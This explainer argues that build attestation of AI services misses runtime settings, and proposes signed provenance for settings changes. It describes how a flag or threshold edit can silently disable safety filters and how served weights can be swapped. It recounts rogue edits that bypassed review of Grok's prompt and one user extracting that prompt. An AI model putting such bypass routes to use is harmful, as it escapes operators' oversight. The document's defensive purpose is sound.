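# Feature flags and dynamic configuration in AI services: bringing runtime settings under attestation

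## What is dynamic configuration, and why does a build attestation miss it?

Dynamic configuration consists of settings that a service reads from outside its build, so that engineers can change them while it runs, without a rebuild. *Safeguarding Dynamic Configuration Changes at Scale*, by Qiu, Teng and colleagues, describes Airbnb's system and gives everyday examples: a new address form for a region launch, a tighter authorization rule, and a timeout that engineers adjust while another service is slow. The most familiar kind of dynamic setting is the feature flag, a named setting that selects between behaviours already present in the code, for everyone or for some requests. AI services use the same mechanisms, and a dynamic setting can decide which model answers a question or whether a filter checks the answer.

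According to @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, over 99% of Meta's thousands of services take their runtime settings from a single system, Configerator, and an engineer's update reaches more than a million servers within seconds.

Security engineers have developed ways to prove to an outsider what software a remote server runs. These proofs start from the build, so they usually don't cover settings that reach the server afterward.

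### From source code to a signed record

The standard terms for describing a build come from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software on its way from authors to users. Source is whatever people write or review directly. A build is the process that turns source and other inputs into outputs. An artifact is any fixed blob of data, such as a container image, which packages a program with the libraries it needs to run.

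A digest and a signature link these cryptographically. A digest is the fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function, and it identifies exact contents. Changing one bit of the image changes the digest, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct a second image with the same digest. A signature binds a statement to a key. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

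Provenance is a signed record of how an artifact came to be: its sources, the process that made it and who approved it. SLSA's build record covers the sources and the process, while a separate part of the specification covers how a source revision came about. A build attestation is provenance of this kind, and it must identify the output by digest. How far a user can trust the record depends on who wrote it. At the lowest of SLSA's three build levels, the record may be unsigned and is trivial to forge. At the second level, a hosted build platform signs it. At the third, the platform also keeps the signing key out of reach of customers' build steps, so a customer's own build script cannot forge the record. A careful user then checks the record against expected values, typically the repository and the build platform.

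Publishers can also record the digests of released artifacts in a transparency log, which is public and meant to be append-only. A publisher who secretly gives one customer a special version must then log it where others can see it, or anyone who checks the log will find it missing. SLSA recommends signing methods that rely on such logs because they also make a stolen key easier to detect.

The SolarWinds attack illustrates why people developed build attestations. Intruders compromised the company's build platform and injected malicious behaviour during each build, so reviewing the source would not have revealed it. Provenance from a hardened platform makes such an attack much harder. But the last threat on SLSA's list, "usage", comes after delivery, and SLSA does not address it. Its example is someone running software with the default credentials, which are a setting.

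### From a signed record to a running machine

Provenance describes a file but doesn't establish whether a particular machine in a data centre is running it. Remote attestation is the technique for establishing that, using a hardware-signed statement of measurements that a distant party can check. A measurement is a digest of software or data, recorded by hardware or by software that something else has already measured.

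*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, distinguishes three parties. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence against acceptable values, called reference values. The relying party uses the verifier's result to decide, for instance, whether to send the machine confidential data. One program can be both verifier and relying party, such as a phone app that checks a server itself before sending it a prompt.

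As the machine starts, each stage measures the next before starting it, so tampered code is recorded before it can run and conceal the change. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, which then measures the operating system kernel. The kernel could then measure an application. Cloud services that handle private data often do this inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor-protected area whose memory the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The launch measurement records what went into the TEE at the start. To stop a machine from reusing old evidence, the verifier can send an unpredictable number, called a nonce, which the machine must include in the signed evidence.

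Provenance links a digest to source code that people have reviewed, and remote attestation links a machine to that digest. Together, they give an outsider strong evidence that the machine is running the reviewed code. For a program that reads only its users' requests after it starts, that evidence would cover most of what an outsider could want to verify.

### How a flag reaches a request

Few services are like that. The usual path of a flag, from an engineer's screen to one user's request, runs roughly as follows.

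An operator edits a rule in a web console. OpenFeature's *Glossary*, part of a vendor-neutral specification for flag software, defines a rule as the logic that assigns a variant of the flag during an evaluation. A rule might turn a feature on for users in one country, for one named customer, or for 10% of all users. For a percentage rule, the software computes a pseudorandom result from a stable value, such as the user's identifier, so that each user keeps getting the same treatment. The flags and all these conditions make up the rule set.

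The flag service then publishes the new rule set. LaunchDarkly, a large commercial provider, streams the update to every server running its library. A server that cannot hold a connection open can poll for changes instead, though LaunchDarkly advises against polling where streaming works. The library fetches the current rules when the application launches and keeps them in memory, by default with no expiry.

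Evaluation happens on the server. When a request arrives, the application calls the library with the flag's name and the evaluation context, which is OpenFeature's term for details such as the user's identity and the server's location and hostname. The library applies the rules to that context in memory and returns a value. A request a millisecond later may get a different value. According to LaunchDarkly's *Flag evaluation rules in server-side SDKs*, the company's libraries for AI applications customize their settings by roughly the same algorithm but do not return the reason for the result.

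If the connection to the service drops, the application keeps using the rules it last received. If the library cannot reach the service at start-up, it uses the default values written in the application code.

Airbnb's arrangement is similar, with one extra step. Qiu and colleagues explain that a small helper program beside each service periodically fetches the settings and stores them locally, and a library inside the service reads that copy. The settings that govern the service are therefore on the same machine as the image but are not part of it.

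### Who can change a setting, and when it takes effect

Engineers use "config" for many kinds of settings. The differences that matter for attestation are when the process reads a setting and who can change it. The table shows the usual arrangement, though individual companies will differ.

| Kind of setting | When the process reads it | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up file inside the image | Once, at start | People who can change the source and run a build |
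| Start-up file supplied from outside | Once, at start | People who run the deployment |
| Environment variable (a named value handed to a process at launch) | Usually once, at start | People who run the deployment |
| Hot-reloaded file | At start, and again when the file changes | Any person or program that can write to the file |
| Remote configuration | At start, then by polling or stream | People and automated tools with write access to the configuration service |
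| Feature flag | Rules arrive by polling or stream; the library evaluates them for each request | People with access to the flag console |
| Experiment | For each request, according to the user's assigned group | People who run the experiment |

Hot reload means applying new settings to a running process without restarting it. The last two rows overlap with remote configuration. A flag is remote configuration with conditions attached, and an experiment is a flag that splits users into groups to measure something. AWS, for example, sells a tool that assigns segments of users to treatment groups on live traffic and compares the outcomes.

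Only the first row describes a file that is part of the build. A build attestation covers that file because the digest is computed from bytes that include it.

One company's settings store can fall under several of these rows. In Meta Tech Podcast's *Configurations* (2026), engineers and their host described services that draw on the same repository but read it at start-up, while running or on every request. Joe Romano, a Meta software engineer, said the settings read at start-up are currently the riskiest and the hardest to test, because a gradual release does not always restart the process, so a fault can go unnoticed until something else restarts it. I expect start-up settings to be easier to attest than per-request flags, however, because only they have a definite moment when something could measure them before the program runs.

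### Two servers with the same digest

The behaviour of an AI service on a given request depends on four things, and one can write it as a function:

behaviour = F(code, weights, settings, request)

The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. A build attestation covers the code and whatever the builders packaged with it, which may include the weights or a digest of them that the code checks on loading. If the server downloads the weights separately with no such check, the attestation doesn't cover them, just as it doesn't cover the settings. Users know what is in the requests they send, but they can't see the settings, which come from the operator.

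Suppose two servers, A and B, run the same image. The program includes a filter that removes certain material from the model's answers. A flag called `output_filter` controls whether the filter runs, and its default in the source code is "on". While debugging, an engineer added a rule in the flag console that turns the flag off for the host named B. Both servers received the same rule set, but each evaluates the flag against its own hostname, so A filters its answers and B sends them out unfiltered.

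A verifier that examines both servers finds the same build provenance, because they run a single image with a single provenance record. The launch measurements also match, assuming identical firmware and start-up options, because each stage measured the same bytes in the same order. The two pieces of signed evidence contain different nonces and are signed with different keys, but every value that describes the software matches. The verifier correctly accepts both servers, since both are running the reviewed code.

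Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attester's state may change immediately after it produces evidence, and the ordinary response is to demand fresher evidence. That would not help here, because the evidence doesn't cover the flag. The verifier could request evidence every second and get the same measurements each time, while the engineer switched the filter off and on in between.

Reading the source code can also mislead a reviewer, who may well see the default value, "on", and conclude that the filter runs. With a library like LaunchDarkly's, the server uses that default when it cannot get a value from the flag service. In normal operation, the setting in the console determines whether the filter runs.

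The attestation is still useful because it establishes that the filter exists and that the server's behaviour is one the reviewed code permits. If the code had no way to skip the filter, no setting could skip it. But the code can permit a very large number of behaviours. A program with 40 independent on-off flags has 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and a verifier who knows only the digest cannot tell which one the server is using. When a setting holds free text, such as instructions that the service puts in front of every user's question, counting combinations is no longer useful.

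### Why teams keep settings outside the build

The people who designed these systems moved settings out of the build on purpose, and for good reasons.

The obvious advantage of dynamic configuration is speed. According to the Meta Tech Podcast, new code at Meta goes out every few hours, and each service rolls it out separately. Delivery of a settings change is promised within one or two minutes, and the change regularly reaches the whole fleet in five seconds or less, with no restarts. That speed matters most when something has broken. If the broken part is a library that many services share, one setting can correct all of them together. The advantage is greater on phones, because a company cannot make everybody install a new version of an app at once. Guo, Demetriou and colleagues report in *MobileConfig* that Meta's developers often make thousands of live configuration changes a day to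 apps on billions of devices.

Gradual release is another reason. New Jersey's *Feature flags*, a guide for developers, describes this as separating deployment (shipping the code) from release (letting people use it). The code for a new feature can sit on every server, switched off, until the team turns it on for a few users and watches the results. Romano noted that a flag can reach a percentage of users, whereas a code rollout reaches a percentage of machines. If the feature causes problems, the team can reverse the change by editing a value instead of rebuilding and reshipping the old version.

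Bad changes can spread just as fast. Romano recalled a faulty setting that crashed everything it reached during testing. Its author thought the alarms were noise and kept retrying, until an automated check on the repeated failures stopped the change before it took the site down. Meta therefore deliberately slows most changes. In the shorter of its two procedures, a change spends 10 to 15 minutes on test machines and another 10 in a single region before it goes everywhere. The longer procedure takes a couple of hours on average. The five-second figure covers only distribution, so an ordinary change takes much longer. Airbnb also reviews and stages its changes, but responders can use a portal to send emergency updates that bypass the normal pipeline.

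The attestation formats can cover settings. Under SLSA, an artifact can be any blob of data, and Birkholz and colleagues expressly allow evidence to include configuration data. A team could gather its settings into a configuration bundle, a complete, versioned set packaged as one file so that it can be hashed and signed, and build that file into the image. But every edit would then produce an image with a new digest, every server would have to restart to use it, and every verifier would need a new reference value before accepting it. @Scale reports that Meta's engineers and their automated tools make several sets of configuration changes per second at peak. Even at a small service, moving a feature from 5% of users to 10%, or turning it off in an emergency, would take a build, a restart and a new round of approvals.

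## How much of an AI service's behaviour can change without a new build?

Settings determine more of the behaviour of an AI service than of an ordinary web service, because a model follows written instructions and engineers can adjust how it picks each word. The table lists the main settings in an AI serving stack, the set of programs that take in requests and run the model. The last column again shows only the usual arrangement, and few companies publish theirs.

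| Setting | What it changes | Where it usually lives |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (text that the service puts in front of every conversation) | Tone, length, refusals, opinions | A file or a remote service; the build, if a client program carries the text |
| Mapping from model name to weights | Which model answers | Start-up options or a remote routing table |
| Routing between groups of servers | Which machine answers, and so which machine's settings apply | The load balancer's configuration |
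| Sampling defaults | How the service picks each word from the model's probabilities | Code, or a file beside the weights; a request can often override them |
| Reasoning effort | How long the model works before it answers | The request, with a default in the client program or a remote service |
| Context limit | How much text the model can take in at once | Start-up options |
| Classifier thresholds and switches | Which requests or answers a filter blocks | A file or a remote service |
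| Tool permissions | What an AI agent may open, run or change | Files on the user's machine, an administrator's policy, remote lists |
| Adapters (small add-ons to the weights) | The model's skills and manner | Files or remote storage, read at start-up or later |

A single sampling setting can have a large effect on a model's output. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, it computes a score for every possible candidate. The service divides these scores by a number called the temperature, converts the results into probabilities, and draws one token. If the best token scores 2 points more than the runner-up, it is about 7 times as likely at temperature 1 and about 55 times as likely at temperature 0.5. Another setting, top-p, limits the draw to the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to reach a threshold,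 typically 0.99 or 0.999 according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

Filters also depend on a threshold that the service can change. A classifier, typically a smaller model, scores a request or an answer for dangerous content, and the service blocks anything that scores above the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 lets through everything that scores between those values, without any change to the classifier or the code.

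Tool permissions matter most for agents, which are AI systems that can take actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on the user's computer. Before it opens a web page, it sends the site's hostname to Anthropic to check against a blocklist. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, it keeps each result for five minutes. Anthropic can therefore block or unblock a site within minutes without a new release, though users can switch the check off.

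A settings file on disk can also differ from what the program has loaded. Claude Code applies new values to a running session when the user saves the file, but Anthropic's *Environment variables* lists exceptions. Features that read a value only at start-up keep the old one, and deleting a line does not unset its value in a running session. Different builds can also interpret the same value differently. Before version 2.1.211, Claude Code could read a timeout of `1e6` (one million) as 1.

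### Replacing weights in a running server

Companies that host open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, commonly use a serving engine, a program that loads the weights and answers requests. Two open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, can change a model's weights without restarting.

vLLM does so with adapters, usually of a type called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Where a layer of the model multiplies its input by a large matrix W, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, up to a scaling factor:

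W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, holds 131,072, less than 1% as many. Adapters are small enough to fetch and swap quickly, but they can change a model's skills, style or tendency to refuse requests.

vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* explains that an operator who sets an environment variable at launch can later load or remove adapters by sending commands to the running server. One option replaces an adapter with new weights under the same name, so a customer who asks for `my-adapter` twice can get answers from different weights. vLLM also accepts plugins called resolvers, which allow a user's request to trigger a change. When a request names an adapter that the server does not have, a resolver looks for it in a local directory, in cloud storage or on Hugging Face, a site for sharing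 models, and loads it.

vLLM's developers warn operators not to use runtime loading in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. They associate same-name replacement with reinforcement learning, in which a training program keeps updating the adapter. The feature's existence is therefore weak evidence that any particular commercial service uses it. But a verifier cannot rule it out from the image's digest, because an environment variable turns it on.

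According to its documentation, SGLang can also replace the base weights from disk without a restart, provided the new model has the same architecture and size. A fine-tuned version of a model normally meets that condition, so an operator could swap a model trained to refuse dangerous requests for a version without that training. SGLang reserves its weight-update commands for administrators, and a server with no administrator key rejects these commands. The key limits who can change the weights, but the change doesn't alter the launch measurement.

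Dynamo, NVIDIA's system for coordinating serving engines across many machines, can load LoRA adapters from local files, cloud storage or Hugging Face without restarting the engines, according to NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*. NVIDIA also lists Dynamo commands that update the weights of running SGLang servers.

### Flag platforms inside AI companies

The companies that build the largest models use the same kinds of flag and experiment platforms as other software companies. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, which sells tools for feature flags and experiments. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the price at $1.1 billion. OpenAI was already a customer, and its announcement, *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), describes the platform as central to how the company ships products. MarTech's *Amplitude and Statsig deal raises questions for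 customers* reports that the analytics company Amplitude later took on Statsig's brand and outside customers, while OpenAI kept the engineers who built the platform.

OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Core Experimentation*, an undated job advertisement, gives the best indication of how widely OpenAI uses Statsig. Teams working on ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex, model measurement and shared infrastructure rely on it to introduce features and roll changes back. The advertisement names no individual flags, so it is unclear whether any of them control safety filters or the choice of model. OpenAI also lists a Statsig plugin that lets Codex toggle flags, edit targeting rules and change dynamic configuration values on request, so a person doesn't have to edit the flags by hand.

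Anthropic gives more detail about Claude Code, which fetches flags from the company to turn on some features. On some plans, these flags affect whether a session starts in auto mode, in which the agent does more without asking for approval. The flags may arrive too late for the first session after an installation or upgrade, so that session can start in manual mode and the next one in auto mode, even though both run the same build on the same computer. Customers who reach the model through another cloud provider, such as Amazon Bedrock, normally get no flags. One variable that stops the fetching is called `DISABLE_GROWTHBOOK`, which suggests that Anthropic uses GrowthBook, an open-source flag platform.

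### Grok's prompt

The clearest cases of a setting changing an AI service's behaviour come from xAI, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X. In February 2025, Grok briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt.

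At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone again changed Grok's prompt without approval. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about a baseball player's salary or a streaming service's name. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes xAI's statement that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. Users posted examples the same day. xAI did not publish the share of replies affected or when its staff first noticed. It promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

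The July 2025 episode began when xAI updated an "upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update restored old instructions that told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok went on to praise Hitler and post antisemitic replies. Staff noticed the next morning, and the update was live for 16 hours. They found the responsible lines partly through ablation, removing pieces one at a time and comparing the results. xAI again did not say what share of replies was affected. It blamed the prompt and not the underlying model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported.

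A build attestation of the model server would have shown the July change only if the upstream code was part of the server's image, because the change would then have altered the image's digest. If another machine assembled the prompts and passed them on, the model server's evidence was the same before, during and after the change.

By July, xAI was publishing Grok's prompts, as it had promised. But Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that the line about political correctness appears nowhere in the published history. xAI updated the public copy by hand. Without a technical link between a published prompt and the running server, readers have to trust the company that the server uses that prompt.

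### Claude's degraded answers in 2025

Anthropic's postmortem describes three overlapping faults in August and September 2025, only one of which began as a plain settings change. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. This occasionally caused the servers to give a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, and a few people who asked questions in English found Thai characters in the answer. The fault affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the change back. Anthropic did not report what share of requests it affected.

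A routing fault lasted longer. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming context limit of a million tokens. On 29 August, a load-balancing change sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed corrected routing logic on 4 September, so the original fault was probably in code, but the change that made it twenty times worse was routine operations work. Each server may have been running exactly the software and settings that Anthropic intended for it. If so, a verifier checking the servers one by one would have found nothing wrong, because the error was in which server received each request.

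The share of users affected was much higher than those percentages. About 30% of Claude Code users who made requests in the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If each request independently has probability p of being misrouted, the chance of at least one misrouted request in n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.8%, that chance reaches 30% after 45 requests. But the errors clustered, because Anthropic's routing tends to send a user's follow-up messages to the server that handled the first one, so some people got a long series of poor answers while others saw nothing unusual.

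The host also made a large difference. On Amazon Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, while on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. The other two faults did not affect these outside platforms. Companies that host open-weight models have at least as much room to differ, because each chooses its own numerical precision, sampling defaults, context limit and prompt format. A customer can download the same weights and check their digest without learning how a particular host runs them.

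The third fault came from new code and a compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip. Anthropic's models compute token probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but a compiler flag, on by default, allows some steps to run in 32 bits. Different steps then produced different results for which token was most likely, and sometimes that token dropped out of consideration. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), it deployed new sampling code and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. A code deployment like this normally gives a server a new digest, so an outsider could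 at least have used attestation to date the change.

Anthropic opened an investigation about three weeks after the first fault, although users had begun to complain in early August. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change. Outsiders had even less information. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a notice from early September in which Anthropic said the fault had hit "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The 16% figure appeared in the postmortem on 17 September.

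### Claude Code in 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic traced another run of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* rules out the servers that run the model as a cause, but does not give the share of requests affected.

In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort setting from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. In its tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon reported that the agent felt less capable, but most kept the new default even though they could change it. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

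The second was a bug in code that Anthropic shipped on 26 March. Claude Code was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead it discarded reasoning on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive. An experiment that ran only for Anthropic's staff made the bug harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how the program displays reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

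The third was an instruction, added to the system prompt on 16 April, to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests while removing prompt lines one at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

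Whether a build attestation covers a setting depends on which program's build it attests. The prompt instruction was a setting in the everyday sense, but a numbered release of Claude Code removed it, so a build attestation for that release would cover the removal. An attestation of the model's servers would not, because Claude Code sends its prompt and effort level to those servers with each request.

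### What testing from outside can detect

An outsider who cannot see the settings can still test for changes in behaviour. The basic design is to choose a fixed set of questions, collect answers in two periods, and check whether the results differ by more than chance. A standard formula gives the number of answers needed in each period:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers before and after the change. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A tester needs about 2,900 answers per period to detect a fall from 80% correct to 77%.

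Faults that affect few requests are much harder to find. Suppose 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of those fail. The score falls from 80% to 79.36%, and the tester needs about 62,000 answers per period to detect the drop. If 16% of requests are misrouted and fail, fewer than 200 answers per period are enough. Anthropic's misrouted requests got worse answers but did not all fail, so a real test would have needed more.

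The formula also assumes that the tester's requests are a fair sample of everyone's. Routing that keeps each user on one server breaks that assumption, because a test account may always be sent to a healthy server. A flag that targets a single customer will never show up in anyone else's tests, however many requests they send.

Some services return the probabilities of the tokens along with the text. A tester then gets several numbers from each request instead of one random draw, so they can detect a small change in the weights or the temperature with far fewer requests. But harmless changes show up too. Rounding can vary with the chip and with how many requests the server processes together, which can shift the probabilities slightly even when the model and its settings are unchanged.

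Both methods can show that something changed, but they rarely show what. Shorter answers could come from a new line in the prompt, a lower effort level, a different adapter or a different model. Even Anthropic's engineers, who could read the code and reverse changes one at a time, found that the three changes of 2026 together looked like broad, inconsistent degradation.

Asking the model about its settings is no more reliable. In July 2025, a user asked Grok 4 Heavy for its system prompt, and it declined, citing instructions not to reveal it. Another user then got it to print what looked like a prompt. Willison pointed out that the refusal might have been a display fault, and that the printed text might have been the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which the model could have found by searching the web.

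## What would give a settings change the same provenance as code?

A settings change would have the same provenance as code if a signed record identified the exact settings before and after the change, the people who wrote and approved it, and the service that published it. Existing standards for code contain most of what such a record needs.

### What the standards record

SLSA recommends a format from in-toto, an open-source project for securing the steps of software production. The in-toto *Statement layer specification* defines a statement as a subject, a predicate type and a predicate. The subject lists one or more artifacts with their digests. The predicate type identifies the kind of claim, such as build provenance or the result of a vulnerability scan, and the predicate holds the details. A signed envelope contains the whole statement.

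The format works for settings as well as code because a verifier matches subjects only by digest, whatever their content type. If no existing predicate fits, SLSA advises people to "invent a new one".

SLSA's predicate for builds records the external parameters, the artifacts the build fetched, and the platform that ran it. At Build Level 3, the list of external parameters must be complete, so that nobody can influence the build through an unrecorded channel. The list of fetched artifacts is required only on a best-effort basis.

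SLSA (2025) added a source track in version 1.2, released that November. SLSA's *Source* defines the track's four levels. The first requires version control. The second requires an unalterable history, with signed evidence of who made each change and when. The third requires the system that hosts the source to enforce the organization's own rules, such as mandatory tests, without gaps. The fourth requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch.

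Neither track covers an artifact once it is in production. SLSA's threat model "does not explicitly model runtime dependencies" but treats each one as "a distinct artifact with its own threats". A rule set that a server fetches after launch resembles a runtime dependency, so under SLSA it would seem to need its own provenance.

### Treating settings as source and build

For settings, a versioned store takes the place of the source repository. SLSA accepts any system, Git or otherwise, that gives each revision a permanent identifier, authenticates the people who make changes, preserves the history and shows reviewers a readable comparison of old and new. Each approval applies to one context and to the final version of a change. If two people approve a threshold for the test servers, they have not approved it for production, and any later edit needs a fresh approval.

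A controlled publishing service takes the place of the build platform. It assembles the approved settings into a configuration bundle and signs its provenance record. This counts as a build under SLSA, whose definition allows a build to leave its input unchanged. The signing key must be inaccessible to the people whose changes the record describes, as at SLSA's third build level.

SLSA advises against inferring from access permissions that only approved changes get through, because permissions are "almost impossible to get right and keep right". A company that relies on permissions in its flag console is making that kind of inference. In May 2025, someone got around xAI's review process for Grok's prompt. If the publishing service signs only changes with two recorded approvals, and the servers reject unsigned settings, an employee can't get around review just by editing the prompt directly.

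### A record for one threshold change

Suppose an engineer raises a classifier's blocking threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, as in the earlier example. The record of that change could look like this, with invented values and shortened digests.

| Field | Sample value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | `answer-filter-settings`, digest `9f3c…` | Identifies the exact new bundle |
| Predicate type | A web address the company controls, ending in `settings-change/v1` | Tells the verifier how to interpret the remaining fields |
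| Previous digest | `41ab…` | Links this record to the one before |
| Change | `block_threshold`: 0.80 → 0.95 | Lets a person read the change |
| Author | Engineer A's authenticated account | Shows who proposed it |
| Reviewers | Engineer B, safety team | Shows who else agreed |
| Target services | `chat-api`, production | Limits where the approval applies |
| Reason | Filter blocks harmless chemistry questions; ticket 4127 | Helps later investigators |
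| Kind of change | Ordinary | Separates it from emergency and automated changes |
| Publisher | `settings-publisher`, build digest `c07e…` | Identifies the service that made the record |
| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:20 UTC | Allows comparison with complaints and incidents |

The publisher's signature is stronger evidence for some fields than for others. The publisher computed both digests and authenticated both accounts, but the reason field contains only what Engineer A typed, and the signature does not show that it is true.

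Matching by digest becomes ambiguous when settings return to an earlier state, as flags often do. If engineers restore the threshold to 0.80 and nothing else has changed, the new bundle has the same bytes as the old one, and so the same digest, `41ab…`. A verifier would find two records for that digest, with different authors and reasons. Including an increasing version number in the bundle gives every release its own digest.

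The bundle that ships may also differ from the one a reviewer saw. If one change lands every second and a review takes ten minutes, 600 other changes land during the review. Large software projects have the same problem with code, and some collect approved changes in a queue and merge them together. Nobody reviews the combined result, so SLSA requires the source control system to attest that the result is exactly the approved changes applied in order. A settings publisher could attest to the same thing, but two sensible changes can still combine badly. One engineer might loosen a filter because a second filter catches whatever it misses, while a colleague switches off the second filter.

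### Facebook's Configerator and Gatekeeper

Facebook, now Meta, had built much of this machinery by 2015. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) described a site where thousands of engineers updated settings thousands of times a day. Mistakes in these updates were a major source of outages.

Configerator provided version control, code review, automated testing and distribution, according to *Facebook Configurator*, part of Continuous Delivery 2.0's series summarizing the paper. A companion tool, Gatekeeper, controlled the release of new features. Pérez (2016) explained in *Python as a configuration language* that Python programs generated the settings and that a schema tool, Thrift, checked their types. Settings like these already have a source and a build in SLSA's sense, because engineers review a program that produces the file servers read.

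Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management* reports that automated tools made 89% of the changes to raw configuration files, which are those not generated by a Python program. About half of all updates changed only one or two lines.

When settings change thousands of times a day, human review is much harder to sustain than record-keeping. Guo and colleagues report that Meta's mobile developers commit settings changes about 15 times as often as code changes, and alter more than 2,700 parameter values in production on an average workday. At 2 kilobytes each, the records would take up about 5 megabytes a day. If a second person spent two minutes reviewing each change, that would take 90 hours a day.

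### Are flags only data?

Given that overhead, an engineer might reasonably object that a flag is only data, and that reviewing the code that reads it is enough. Most settings do look like simple values. In one of Meta's most popular Android apps, 69% of the parameters were yes-or-no values and another 23% were whole numbers.

But the rule set behind a yes-or-no flag contains conditions. "Off for accounts in Germany less than 30 days old, on for everyone else" is an if-statement, whether an engineer types it in a code editor or picks it from menus. Gatekeeper's rules consist of such conditions, and they can draw on external data stores, according to Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management* instalment on rolling releases. When they do, the flag's result can change even if the code and the rule set have not.

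If a rule can test k yes-or-no facts about a request, there are 2ᵏ kinds of request, and the rule set can choose "on" or "off" for each. That allows 2 to the power 2ᵏ different behaviours. With five facts, a single flag has 2³² possible behaviours, or about 4.3 billion. These rule sets are easier to review than ordinary programs in one respect, because they usually have no loops. A tool could therefore list all 32 kinds of request and show the reviewer which ones a change affects.

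Even a single number, with no condition attached, can turn a filter off. If a classifier's scores run from 0 to 1, a threshold of 1.01 disables the filter. The reviewed code could prevent this by rejecting any threshold above 0.95. The objection is much stronger for settings with such limits, and a team might sensibly let one person change those settings, provided the publisher still records the change.

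Any exemption should depend on what the code will accept, not on how someone labels the file. SLSA gives the example of a project that requires review for everything except documentation, which it identifies by the `.md` extension. An attacker can then submit a malicious program called `help.md` without review.

### Consoles, optimizers and AI agents

Many flags have no repository behind them, because the web console writes each edit straight to a database. The simplest remedy is to have the console submit each edit to a versioned store that the publishing service reads from. Configerator combined web editing with version control, so engineers don't have to give up their consoles. A console could itself be the versioned store if it met SLSA's requirements. An ordinary audit log would not be enough if an administrator could alter it, or if it recorded that a rule had changed without preserving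 the full rule set before and after.

Emergencies are awkward because SLSA requires a control to operate continuously before anyone can claim it. If a team suspends review to push an urgent fix, the period of continuous review starts again from a later revision. A team that did this every month could never claim more than a month of continuous review. One solution is for two people to approve the emergency setting in advance, so that a single responder can switch a feature off without bypassing review.

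Optimizers raise a different problem, because no person chooses the value. Meta tunes parameters such as how much data an app fetches in advance with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to pick promising values to try. In SLSA's terms, it makes more sense to treat the optimizer as a build platform and the number as its output than to treat the number as source, because no person wrote or reviewed it. People would review the optimizer's code, its goal and the range of values it may choose. The record would identify the code, the approved range and the data the optimizer used, and the publisher would reject any value outside the range.

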